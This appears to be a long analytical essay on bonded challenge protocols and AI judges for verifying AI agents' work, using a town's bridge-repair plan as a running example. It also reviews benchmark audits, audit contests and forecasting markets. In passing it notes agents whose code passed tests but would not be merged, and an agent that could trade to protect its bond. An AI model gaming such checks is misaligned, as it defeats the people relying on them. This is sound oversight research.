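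The method requires errors to have a "witness", meaning evidence that a judge can check by looking at a small part of the answer, such as a test that a program fails or a step in a proof that doesn't follow. This is close to Shi and Joo's requirement that tasks be "tractably falsifiable".

Marro and colleagues tested the method with eight AI models and 44 areas of mathematics:

1. Each model writes one question in each area and answers it.
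2. The other models try to find faults in the question and the answer. If a fault is upheld, the model can try again, up to five times in total, and if it never succeeds the question is dropped.
3. The other seven models answer the questions that remain.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or challenges it by pointing to a specific fault.
5. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each.
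6. Models that took no part in the dispute act as judges. If they disagree, a person with a master's degree or a doctorate decides.

The challenger can say that the answer is incorrect or too obscure to check. Anyone who shows that the question is defective gets it removed, and neither side wins.

#### How many challenges succeeded

The models gave 1,819 answers to valid questions and challenged 618 of them, or 34 percent. The AI judges upheld 566 challenges, rejected 10 and passed 44 on to people. These add up to 620, two more than the number of challenges the paper reports. The final tally of wins implies that people upheld about 27 of those 44, which would mean that about 96 percent of all challenges succeeded.

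This success rate is high in large part because many of the answers were wrong. The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and Marro and colleagues used a stronger model as a reference. By that measure, GPT-3.5 answered only 16 percent of questions correctly, while the four best models answered about 97 to 99 percent correctly.

Suppose a critic challenges 95 percent of wrong answers and 4 percent of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, 96 percent of its challenges are justified. If 2 percent are wrong, only 33 percent of the same critic's challenges are justified. When strong solvers do the work, the share of justified challenges should therefore be much lower than in this experiment.

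The same reference model agreed with 88 to 96 percent of the critics' verdicts. Even GPT-3.5, which answered poorly, reached 95 percent as a critic. This supports the idea that finding faults is easier than avoiding them, at least in mathematics. But a single reference model can make mistakes, and it may share some of them with the critics.

#### Errors that nobody challenged

To find errors the process had missed, Marro and colleagues compared surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The reference model found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2 percent.

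Most of these pairs involved a weaker model. The two answers contradicted each other 14.5 to 18.3 percent of the time when one came from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4 percent of the time among the four strongest models. This test can't detect an error that two models share, because their answers then agree. It also treats a proof with a faulty step as consistent with a sound proof of the same result.

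#### What the judging cost

People spent about 90 hours ruling on 186 claims, or about half an hour per claim, including preliminary runs and disputes about questions. Reading all 1,819 answers in full would almost certainly have taken far longer. The judges could use any tool, including AI models, and could skip questions outside their expertise. Running the AI models cost about $3,300, including preliminary studies.

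Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn and found that the rankings barely changed. This is weak evidence for AI judges. People had decided only 44 of the disputes about answers, and the models differed so much in ability that even quite different rulings on those 44 could hardly have changed the ranking.

#### Challenging an answer for being unclear

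The rule on obscure answers could help with open-ended work. The retired engineer can't easily prove that the bridge plan repairs the bridges in the wrong order. But if the plan gives no reason for the order, she could challenge it for leaving out the traffic forecast and corrosion estimate the order depends on, and the judge would only have to see that they are missing.

An agent that expects such challenges has a reason to explain its choices. But every plan leaves something unexplained, so a challenger could always win by asking for one more calculation unless the town specified which decisions need reasons.

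### Rejecting work after any objection

In critique-resilient benchmarking, a judge decides whether an objection is valid. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler rule that rejects a proof as soon as any AI checker reports a flaw.

In the simplest version, several checkers read the whole proof. Another version divides the proof into short sections and tells each checker to concentrate on one. A third, called progressive verification, combines the two. For a 24-line proof, one checker reads the whole proof, then two concentrate on 12 lines each, and then four concentrate on six lines each. The process runs up to seven checks and stops early if a checker finds a flaw. Obvious mistakes therefore take few checks to catch, and only proofs that pass the early checks get a close reading.

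A majority vote would work badly here because errors are hard to spot. If each checker has a 40 percent chance of noticing a particular error, there is only a 17 percent chance that at least six out of ten notice it, but a 99.4 percent chance that at least one does. In the experiments, majority voting hardly improved on a single reading, while rejecting a proof after any objection kept improving the results as checkers were added.

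Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 300 proofs for difficult competition problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs, and only those with full marks counted as correct.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 92.3% | about 68% | 0.6 cents |
| Progressive verification, up to seven checks | 85.7% | 84.2% | 1.4 cents |

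The model missed about 16 percent of faulty proofs, down from about 32 percent, but it rejected 14.3 percent of correct proofs, up from 7.7 percent. Twelve full readings gave a slightly better balance between the two rates than progressive verification did, but they cost 7.1 cents per proof, five times as much.

These figures count every rejection of a faulty proof as a success, even if the checker flagged the wrong step. The *FindTheFlaws* examples illustrate that a critic can give the correct verdict without finding the real error.

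Huang and colleagues also let a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, revise its solutions in response to objections. On the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it scored 13 out of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve full readings, and 22 with progressive verification. The progressive version used nearly eight times as much computation as a direct attempt, and its score on one problem fell from 6 to 4. With only six problems, some of the overall gain could be due to chance.

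#### How false alarms multiply

Suppose each checker wrongly objects to 5 percent of good plans. The probability that at least one of k independent checkers objects to a good plan is:

1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>

With one checker, this is 5 percent, and with ten it is 40 percent. Now suppose each checker also notices 40 percent of bad plans and that 50 out of every 1,000 plans are bad. The rule then gives these results:

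| Checkers | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 50 | 48 of 950 | 30% |
| 3 | 39 of 50 | 135 of 950 | 22% |
| 10 | 50 of 50 | 381 of 950 | 12% |
| 20 | 50 of 50 | 609 of 950 | 8% |

After the tenth checker, there are hardly any bad plans left to catch, so more checkers mostly reject good ones. If the town instead required at least two of the ten to object, it would still reject 95 percent of bad plans but only 9 percent of good ones. But two people who object to different parts of a plan don't confirm each other's objections.

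Another solution is to have a judge review every objection. Ten checkers would raise about 675 objections per 1,000 plans, 475 of them to good plans. If each ruling costs $2,000, the town would pay an average of $1,350 per plan. Combining objections to the same plan into one dispute would reduce the cost.

A judge is hard to avoid when challengers earn money by objecting. If the town rejected every plan that anyone objected to, and paid the person who objected, somebody would object to every plan. The checkers in these experiments, by contrast, had nothing to gain from a rejection.

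Together, the checkers also raised fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. If seven independent checkers each rejected 7.7 percent of correct proofs, together they would reject 43 percent. The actual figure was 14.3 percent. This may be partly because checkers made the same mistakes, or had less to object to when they concentrated on a few lines. It may also be because some of the alarms were correct.

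#### When the answer key is wrong

Huang and colleagues read samples of proofs that human graders had marked correct but the AI models had rejected. They sorted the models' objections into critical errors the graders had missed, minor errors, and nonsense.

| Model | Critical errors | Minor errors | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
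| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Only 4 of GPT-5-mini's 20 apparent false alarms were groundless. If the sample is representative, the model rejected about 3 percent of the supposedly correct proofs for no good reason. Whether minor errors justify a rejection depends on how strict the client wants to be. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, was a much worse challenger: 18 of its 20 objections were groundless.

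The researchers assessed their own method, and the samples are small. Still, the results show that comparison with an expert answer key can make a good challenger look worse than it is.

### Audits of established tests

Other audits have found errors in answer keys and tests that developers had relied on to compare AI models. The organizations that ran the audits wanted more reliable scores, and nobody posted a bond. The audits therefore show what careful checking can find, but not whether a bond would attract people to do it.

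FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems. Some of these errors may have been in the wording of a problem rather than its answer. The errors occurred even though the problems were meant to have definite answers that a computer could check.

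SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs. It has 500 problems, all screened by people, and grades each solution by running tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

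That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems where a faulty test was likely to show up. An audit of failures is also poor at finding tests that are too lenient, because those let bad solutions pass.

In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Typical problems included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

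In a later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of such projects reviewed solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents in both studies are older than the best agents of late 2026, which may write cleaner code.

The maintainers were applying standards that the tests didn't include. A challenger who finds unreadable code may have a good case, but only if the client expects the code to meet the project's usual standards as well as pass the tests. The judge then has to know what those standards are.

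### Paying people to find faults

Companies that write smart contracts often pay strangers to look for security flaws before launch. In an audit contest, the company puts up a prize fund and publishes its code for a few days or weeks. Participants report flaws, and a judge decides which reports are valid and how serious each flaw is.

Code4rena, a platform for such contests, has used a formula that gives 10 shares of the fund for a serious flaw and 3 for a medium one. If n people report the same flaw, each receives the flaw's shares multiplied by 0.9<sup>n−1</sup> and divided by n. Three people who report the same serious flaw get 2.7 shares each. Like Truebit's shrinking jackpots, this formula makes it less profitable to report one flaw from several accounts.

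The size of the fund doesn't depend on the number of flaws, so each flaw is worth more when flaws are rare. This eases the verifier's dilemma, because someone who finds the only serious flaw can win most of the fund. The company pays for the search in advance and needs no bond from the programmers.

The formula also gives participants a reason to argue about one another's findings. Suppose a fund of $50,000 rewards one serious flaw and two medium ones, each found by a different person. The finder of the serious flaw receives $31,250 and the others $9,375 each. If the judge lowers the serious flaw to medium, each person receives $16,667. The finder of that flaw then loses $14,583 because of the severity ruling, even though everyone may agree that the flaw exists and how it works.

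Sherlock, another contest platform, lets participants escalate a disputed ruling. In 2023, they did this by staking 10 USDC, a digital currency, worth about $10 in total. Anyone with a good argument can afford that, but such a small stake does little to discourage bad arguments. With $14,583 at issue, an appeal would be worth $10 even with a one in a thousand chance of success.

Fewer people have a reason to challenge scientific papers, because a reader who finds an error usually gains nothing by reporting it. The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays people to check influential papers. Malte Elson, one of its founders, described the payments in *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* (2024). Reviewers receive a base fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, depending on how serious the errors they find are.

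The base fee covers a reviewer's time even if she finds no error, whereas a challenger in Shi and Joo's protocol has to find one to cover hers. The bonus gives the reviewer a reason to look closely but also to exaggerate the errors she finds, so someone else has to judge how serious they are, as in an audit contest.

At these rates, a paper with no errors costs up to 1,000 francs to check, and one with a very serious error costs up to 3,500. Authors also have to agree to the review, so the error rate among the papers checked may be lower than in published research as a whole. A bond would strengthen this selection by giving researchers who doubted their results another reason to decline.

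## Work whose results arrive later

The reviewers in these audits could find an error as soon as they had the work. With long-term work, the evidence may not exist yet, and a client's options depend on why the evidence is delayed.

Sometimes the work itself takes years. If an engineer inspects eight of the town's bridges each year for five years, the town can check her first eight reports while she works on the next eight. The agent that writes the bridge plan finishes in days, but the plan's effects take five years to appear.

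The town's goals can also change in the meantime. If a hospital opens on the east side in year three, the town may start to care more about ambulance routes than about the total number of closures. A plan that served the old goal well will then look poor. A judge should apply the goal in the brief the agent received, so that the agent doesn't bear the risk of the town changing its mind. If the town wants something else, it should pay for a revision.

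### When the challenge window closes first

The town needs a plan it can rely on before it starts the first repairs, and the agent wants its bond back. Both are reasons to close the challenge window after a few weeks. But by then nobody has evidence about year four, so a plan can become final and later turn out to be wrong. The town can't wait for that evidence the way UMA's voters can when they answer "too early".

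The town can, however, decide whether to use the plan before it decides whether to return the bond. It could start the repairs after three weeks and keep the bond for five years. A ruling in year four could then still change who gets the money, although it couldn't undo an eleven-week closure.

Shi and Joo are inconsistent about how long a solver's bond stays at risk. Their protocol returns the bond when the window closes without a valid challenge. But when they discuss evaluating AI models, they say that people can challenge any behaviour they observe after deployment and profit if a claim about the model fails. That works only if the bond hasn't been returned. A client could set a window of several years in the task's constraints, but they don't discuss what this would cost.

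### What a five-year bond costs

Suppose the agent could earn 8 percent a year on its money. Over five years, $10,000 would grow to $14,693, so posting it as a bond for that long would cost the agent $4,693 in forgone returns. Posting it for three weeks would cost about $46. The agent will probably add the difference to its fee.

Delay also weakens the threat of losing the bond. If the agent discounts future money at 10 percent a year, perhaps because its operator might go out of business, a $10,000 penalty five years away deters it as much as a $6,209 penalty today (10,000 / 1.1<sup>5</sup>). The bond would have to be $16,105 to deter the agent as much as an immediate $10,000 penalty, and posting it would cost the agent about $7,559 in forgone return.

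Holding the bond in an account that pays interest would help with both problems. At 4 percent, the bond grows to $12,167. If the agent receives the interest along with the bond, the agent's forgone return falls to $2,527, and the total it stands to lose has a present value of $7,554.

Challengers have to wait too. In the earlier example, the basic condition required a bond of more than $10,000. A resident who pays for the $500 check now but can prove the error only in year five needs a bond of more than $16,105 at the same 10 percent discount rate. If she waited for cracks to appear, her case would cost less to prepare but would come too late to prevent the closure.

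#### Shi and Joo's discounted condition

Shi and Joo do have a version of their condition with discounting:

Σ δ<sup>t</sup> (P<sub>e,t</sub> × B<sub>t</sub> − F<sub>t</sub>) > 0

Here t is 0 for the first challenge, 1 for the first appeal, and so on. The discount factor δ is below 1, so later rounds count less. The other symbols are the probability of an error, the bond and the cost of a challenge in each round. Shi and Joo say that the value of exposing an error must remain positive at every level, but their formula requires only a positive total.

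Suppose a first challenge loses an average of $500 and an appeal earns an average of $2,000. With δ = 0.9, the total is −500 + 0.9 × 2,000, or $1,300, which satisfies the condition. But an appeal requires a first challenge, and a resident won't lose $500 so that a stranger can profit later. She might bring the first challenge if she could count on bringing the appeal herself.

The opposite pattern also satisfies the condition. If a first challenge earns $1,500 and an appeal loses $1,000, the total is $600. Residents will then challenge bad plans, but nobody will appeal a wrong ruling. Each round is worth contesting only if P<sub>e,t</sub> × B<sub>t</sub> exceeds F<sub>t</sub> in that round.

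The formula also doesn't account for how long evidence takes to arrive, because t counts rounds rather than years. Two rounds in the month after submission give the same total as two rounds in year five.

### Bad luck and bad work

Suppose the town has kept the bond, and a resident claims it when the bridge cracks and closes in year four. She still has to show that the agent planned carelessly, and the closure is weak evidence of that.

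Suppose that 5 percent of plans are careless, and that a bridge's chance of a long closure over the five years is 15 percent under a careless plan and 5 percent under a careful one. Out of 2,000 bridges, 100 have a careless plan, and 15 of those close. Of the 1,900 with a careful plan, 95 close. Only 15 of the 110 closures, or 14 percent, follow careless planning.

A rule that takes the bond after any long closure would therefore punish mostly careful agents. With 40 bridges whose closures are independent, 87 percent of careful plans and nearly all careless ones lead to at least one long closure. On average, a careless agent would lose only about $1,270 more than a careful one, less than the $2,000 it saves by guessing.

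The number of closures is better evidence. Five or more long closures follow 5 percent of careful plans and 74 percent of careless ones. If the town takes the bond only when there are five or more, carelessness costs the agent about $6,900 on average in year five, or $4,300 today at a 10 percent discount rate. This is enough to deter guessing, although about a quarter of careless agents still get their bond back.

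But closures aren't independent, since a hard winter can damage many bridges at once. The town could allow for this by comparing itself with neighbouring towns that had the same winter. It would be harder to allow for the town's own actions. If the council postponed the year-two repairs to save money, that decision may have caused the closure in year four.

Penalties for bad outcomes also affect what the agent writes. An agent that is penalized for long closures but not for unnecessary repairs will schedule early repairs for every doubtful bridge, and the town will have to pay for them.

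### Keeping someone responsible

For large blockchain systems, Shi and Joo suggest giving each module and each upgrade its own bond and challenge window. The town could similarly ask for the schedule eight bridges at a time, with a $2,000 bond each year. The agent could reuse the $2,000, so its forgone return over five years would fall from $4,693 to about $939. The agent could also use the latest inspection reports for each stage.

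This arrangement suits work that produces evidence along the way, such as the five years of inspections. It suits the plan less well, because each year's schedule can be sound while the order across the years is poor. The agent also risks no more than $2,000 at a time, and a year-one decision can still go wrong in year four, after its stage has closed.

The town could instead hold back $10,000 of the agent's fee and release $2,000 after each year. The agent then needs no savings to take the job and gives up about $2,960 in returns. But only $4,000 remains in year four, so the town has less to take just as more evidence appears. If the town keeps whatever it doesn't release, it also profits from finding fault, so a third party should hold the money.

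Another possibility is to return the bond after a few weeks but reopen the case if new evidence appears. A penalty would then require money that can still be collected, so an agent that writes many plans could leave one standing deposit behind all of them. A $50,000 deposit behind 20 plans would tie up $2,500 per plan instead of $10,000, but it would cover only five bonds if the same mistake ruined every plan.

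The rules would also have to define what counts as new evidence. Anyone could have compared the load rating with the inspection report in the first few weeks, so letting a resident raise that comparison four years later would reward her for waiting. Corrosion that no one could have measured at the time is a better reason to reopen a case, so even under a strict rule the agent can never treat its old work as settled.

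Insurance avoids the argument about fault. Suppose an insurer promises to pay the town $100,000 if there are five or more long closures. Based on the figures above, it would pay an average of about $4,800 on a careful plan and $73,700 on a careless one. If 5 percent of plans are careless and the insurer can recognize them by reading them, a $500 inspection saves it an average of about $3,400 per policy. The insurer therefore has a reason to check the plan at the start, while the town can still change it.

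The agent has little reason to be careful under this arrangement unless careless work raises its premium or makes it lose the job. A hard winter could also force the insurer to pay many towns at once. Shi and Joo mention a related idea, that people who depend on an audited contract could hedge the remaining risk by "trading against the audit", but they don't describe how the trade would work.

### Judging the work instead of its results

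The town could also ignore the results and have a judge assess how the agent worked. She could check whether it used the latest inspection reports, estimated the risk of each delay and gave reasons for the order of repairs. She can do this within weeks, without penalizing the agent for bad luck. If she does it later, she has to consider only what the agent could have known at the time, which is difficult once she knows which bridge cracked.

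An agent can follow every step and still plan badly. It also has a reason to produce records that look thorough.

Checking long work in detail takes a lot of time, and AI models might make it faster. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on tasks that take an AI agent many steps, including legal and banking work, business spreadsheets and code changes. An agent did each task ten times. The same model then checked the results against the source files, without seeing the reference answers or the marking criteria.

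Agreement among the ten runs did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On one set of professional tasks, 34 percent of the answers that all ten runs shared were wrong. When the runs disagreed on a point, at least one was right 74 percent of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47 percent of the time.

VeriHarness divides the checking between separate copies of the model. A "disagreement resolver" looks for where the results differ and searches the files for evidence that settles each difference. A "consensus challenger" challenges what all the results have in common, including requirements that every run missed. Another copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best result and corrects it.

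In the researchers' illustration, two runs take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. The resolver establishes that the final report replaced the draft. All three runs label the figure as dollars, but the challenger finds in the source that it is in euros.

The table shows average scores across five sets of tasks.

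| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One run without checking | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten runs | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, which compares results in pairs on each criterion | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| A checker with access to the files but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing a result | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
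| The best of the ten runs, as picked by the graders | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained 6.2 points with one model and 6.4 with the other (from unrounded scores). Both kinds of checking contributed. With Claude Opus 4.8, the resolver alone scored 54.3 and the challenger alone 52.6. Without written guidance on typical mistakes, the score fell to 53.8.

On the professional tasks, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten runs had right, but it still missed many shared errors. In about 70 percent of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step.

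Choosing a result cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and correcting it cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of the ten runs. Such checks would be cheap relative to $10,000 bonds, but the corrected work still fell well short of the graders' standards.

The experiment can't show whether work that passes such checks also turns out well years later, because the graders scored everything as soon as it was finished.

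### Paying for forecasts before anyone knows the truth

The town could pay engineers to forecast year four. Waiting five years to reward the accurate ones would bring back the problems of delay, so researchers have looked for ways to pay forecasters sooner.

#### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring forecasts against the last forecast instead of the true outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. Forecasters earn money for moving the market towards the final forecast, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee.

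If a forecaster changes the market's probability from p to q, and the final forecast is r, she earns a fixed amount multiplied by:

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose the question is whether the town will have five or more long closures, and an engineer raises the forecast from 20 to 30 percent. If the fixed amount is $1,000, she gains $82 when the final forecast is 40 percent and loses $26 when it is 20 percent.

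She could try to mislead the later forecasters, but her influence shrinks as they add their own information. With enough of them, she should expect the final forecast to be close to her honest estimate. By the paper's formula, if each forecaster has a private yes-or-no clue that is right 90 percent of the time, 11 later forecasters keep the gap within one percentage point. If the clues are right 70 percent of the time, it takes 45, and at 60 percent it takes 149. The town would have to pay each of them a flat fee, so the method is expensive for questions on which everyone has only weak evidence.

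The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational and indifferent to risk, that they start from the same beliefs, and that their clues are independent given the true outcome. Engineers who all rely on the same faulty corrosion table would violate the last condition, and their final forecast would repeat the table's error.

The model also assumes that gathering information takes no effort. Everyone repeating the previous forecast is another equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this pays nothing, but it also saves each engineer the effort of reading the plan. They call experiments the most important next step.

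*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also requires that traders not care about the outcome and that their predictions not affect it. Both conditions would fail if the town used the final forecast to decide whether to adopt the plan or take the agent's bond, because the agent could then trade to protect its bond. The paper also notes likely difficulties in a market that anyone can join, where one person could presumably trade under many names and have a good chance of trading last.

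*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a simpler version in which participants trade with equal amounts of play money and a random draw decides the result. The final price sets the odds, so a price of 70 percent gives "yes" a 70 percent chance of winning. The paper claims that participants can be led to share what they know in a chat and trade as if the truth would decide the result, but it describes some of the supporting reasoning as not fully formalized.

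#### Settling a market on evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) object to using beliefs as a substitute for truth. In their market, traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence decides the result. An AI model checks each submission, and people can dispute its decision by putting up a stake.

Their main example is a market on which of two AI models is better at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers as evidence. Once they have submitted a set number, the market draws a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more questions correctly. If model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 40, A might have an 88 percent chance of winning, depending on a setting the market's creator chooses.

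The draw keeps any single question from deciding the market. At that setting, replacing one question that only A can answer with one that both can answer lowers A's chance by about one percentage point, so traders gain little by hiding evidence. But the method has to count pieces of evidence. That makes sense for test questions, but much less sense for the order of the repairs, where a $30,000 traffic study shouldn't count the same as one engineer's opinion.

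#### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

Everyone could also submit the same lazy guess and get paid. Karger and colleagues show that this stops being an equilibrium if at least one forecaster always makes an effort and the others know it. Someone with private information may still leave it out because she doubts that the other team has it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent.

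In their first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers told one group it would be scored against the real outcomes and another it would be scored against a panel of expert forecasters. A third group received no score. On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 for the group scored against outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against experts and −0.34 for the unscored group. The two scored groups were statistically indistinguishable on this measure, although the group scored against experts did slightly worse on a second one.

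In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) points out that this experiment didn't test the method as proposed, because participants predicted the judgments of a separate expert panel instead of those of another group like their own. They may have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth. Four weeks is also much shorter than the five years the town has to look ahead.

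The second experiment did use two teams, each with about a dozen accomplished forecasters. In August 2020, they estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but they underestimated the number of deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

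In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions but acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding forecasts that nobody can verify and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. One reason is that most are too complicated for participants to understand how to earn the reward.

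Lehmann also notes that scoring against the truth encourages honesty even when verification is unlikely, as long as there is some chance of it. The town could ask engineers to estimate the corrosion on all 40 bridges, then physically test one bridge chosen at random and score only the estimates for that bridge. The engineers would have a reason to be honest about every bridge, although the reward would have to be 40 times as large as if the town tested them all. The test can measure how much steel is left today, but the engineers would still have to guess how hard the winter of year four will be.

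## What surviving a challenge shows

If no one objects to a town's bridge plan during the challenge window, the town still has to decide how far to rely on the plan. That depends on how closely people looked at it, which the town can't tell from the lack of objections.

### Correct, not refuted and not examined

Work is correct if it meets the standard that applies to it, unrefuted if somebody has examined it and nobody has shown an error, and unexamined if nobody has looked at it. Correctness is a property of the work, while the other two statuses describe what people have done with it. So a plan with a wrong load rating can remain unrefuted for years, and a flawless plan can remain unexamined.

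Work that nobody refutes becomes final when the challenge window closes, even if nobody examined it. Survival is hard to interpret even when someone did. Marro and colleagues considered scoring AI models separately as writers of questions and as critics of the answers. But an answer could survive either because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake. The results look the same in both cases, so they gave up on separate scores.

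The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Shi and Joo cite, called a scientific theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. He thought the severity of the tests mattered more than their number. By this standard, a plan that nobody has read is not corroborated. Popper also denied that corroboration makes a theory probable. But a town that has to act on a plan needs to know how likely the plan is to be sound, and it can estimate this if it knows how often similar plans are faulty.

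### How much silence is worth

The town can conclude from the lack of objections that the work is probably right only if someone looked at the work, could have found an error in it, could have proved the error to a judge, and would have gained by objecting.

Shi and Joo assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error "at finite cost", but a finite cost can still be very large. Their falsification condition is meant to make objecting profitable. For tasks that attract little notice, they suggest "subsidized challengers", who are funded to investigate whether or not they expect a profit. This funding helps ensure that somebody investigates, but not that they find the error or can prove it.

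Suppose 200 of every 1,000 plans are faulty. People examine half of all plans, chosen without regard to quality, and identify 60 percent of the faulty ones they examine. They challenge every faulty plan they identify and no correct ones. They therefore examine 100 faulty plans and challenge 60, which leaves 140 faulty plans unchallenged, along with all 800 correct ones. Of these 940 unchallenged plans, 14.9 percent are faulty.

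Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. If f is the share of work that is faulty, e the share that people examine, and d the share of faulty work that examiners detect, the probability that unchallenged work is faulty is:

f(1 − ed) / (1 − fed)

The table keeps f at 20 percent and changes the other two rates.

| Work examined | Faults found | Faulty share of unchallenged work | Faulty share of examined, unrefuted work |
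|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

In every row, 20 percent of unexamined plans are faulty, because nobody has learned anything about them. A platform that published which plans people had examined would therefore give its clients useful information. Paying for more examinations has a limited effect. If examiners find only 60 percent of faults, 9.1 percent of unchallenged plans are still faulty when they examine every plan.

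These figures assume that examiners can prove whatever they find and always gain by objecting. Suppose instead that they examine 95 percent of plans, find 90 percent of the faults in them, can prove 70 percent of what they find, and gain by objecting in 80 percent of those cases. Multiplying these rates shows that only 48 percent of faulty plans draw a challenge, which leaves 11.5 percent of unchallenged plans faulty.

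False alarms change the result less. If challengers also objected to 5 percent of the correct plans in the original example, the share of unchallenged plans that are faulty would rise from 14.9 to 15.6 percent.

The accuracy of accepted work can depend much more on the solvers' error rate than on the challenges. If only 1 percent of plans are faulty before any challenge, challenges at the original rates of examination and detection reduce this to 0.7 percent. A platform could truthfully advertise that 99.3 percent of its accepted work is correct, even though 99 percent would have been correct without challengers.

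The town doesn't know these rates, but it can estimate how many faults remain by having two engineers check the same plans separately. Suppose the first finds 30 faults and the second finds 20, including 15 of the first engineer's 30. The second engineer found half of the first's faults, so she probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of about 40. Together they found 35, so about five remain. But the estimate leaves out any faults that neither engineer could have noticed.

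### Errors that survive a well-funded process

Larger rewards attract more people to look, but some errors survive anyway.

#### Omissions nobody thought to look for

Suppose an AI model writes up a patient's visit and leaves out a penicillin allergy. Someone who checks every sentence of the write-up will find nothing wrong.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines how AI judges review AI-written clinical notes. A panel checked the errors the judges reported and confirmed 32.2 percent of the wrong doses but only 6.1 percent of the omissions. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission gives the judge no text to quote.

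*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models often failed to identify deleted passages even when they were also given the original document. A deleted passage should be easier to find than a missing argument. Newer models may do better, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests that capability alone doesn't solve the problem. The study planted errors in lists of acceptable answers. On lists with an exact definition, a frontier model caught wrongly included items 28 percentage points above chance, but missing items only 4 points above. More capable models were more willing to suggest additions, but no better at suggesting the right ones.

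Checklists help catch predictable omissions. In the clinical study, an automated prompt search produced a prompt that had the judge list items and check for each one. Any such list would include allergies, but a checklist for a bridge repair plan might not include a cheaper way to do the repair. Shi and Joo claim that when one agent selects software tools for another, challengers can profit from exposing "any omission", but this is true only if a challenger thinks of the missing tool.

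#### Blind spots that all challengers share

Suppose an AI agent drafts an employment contract under Colombian law and gets a notice period wrong. Twenty people check the contract, each by asking an AI model, and every model makes the same mistake. Their twenty checks provide little more evidence that the contract is correct than one check would.

This is a realistic worry. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

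Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one review with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7 percent, so more than 40 percent of the errors still survived both reviews. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. Song couldn't verify some of the session records, so these figures need independent confirmation.

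#### Evidence that only the solver holds

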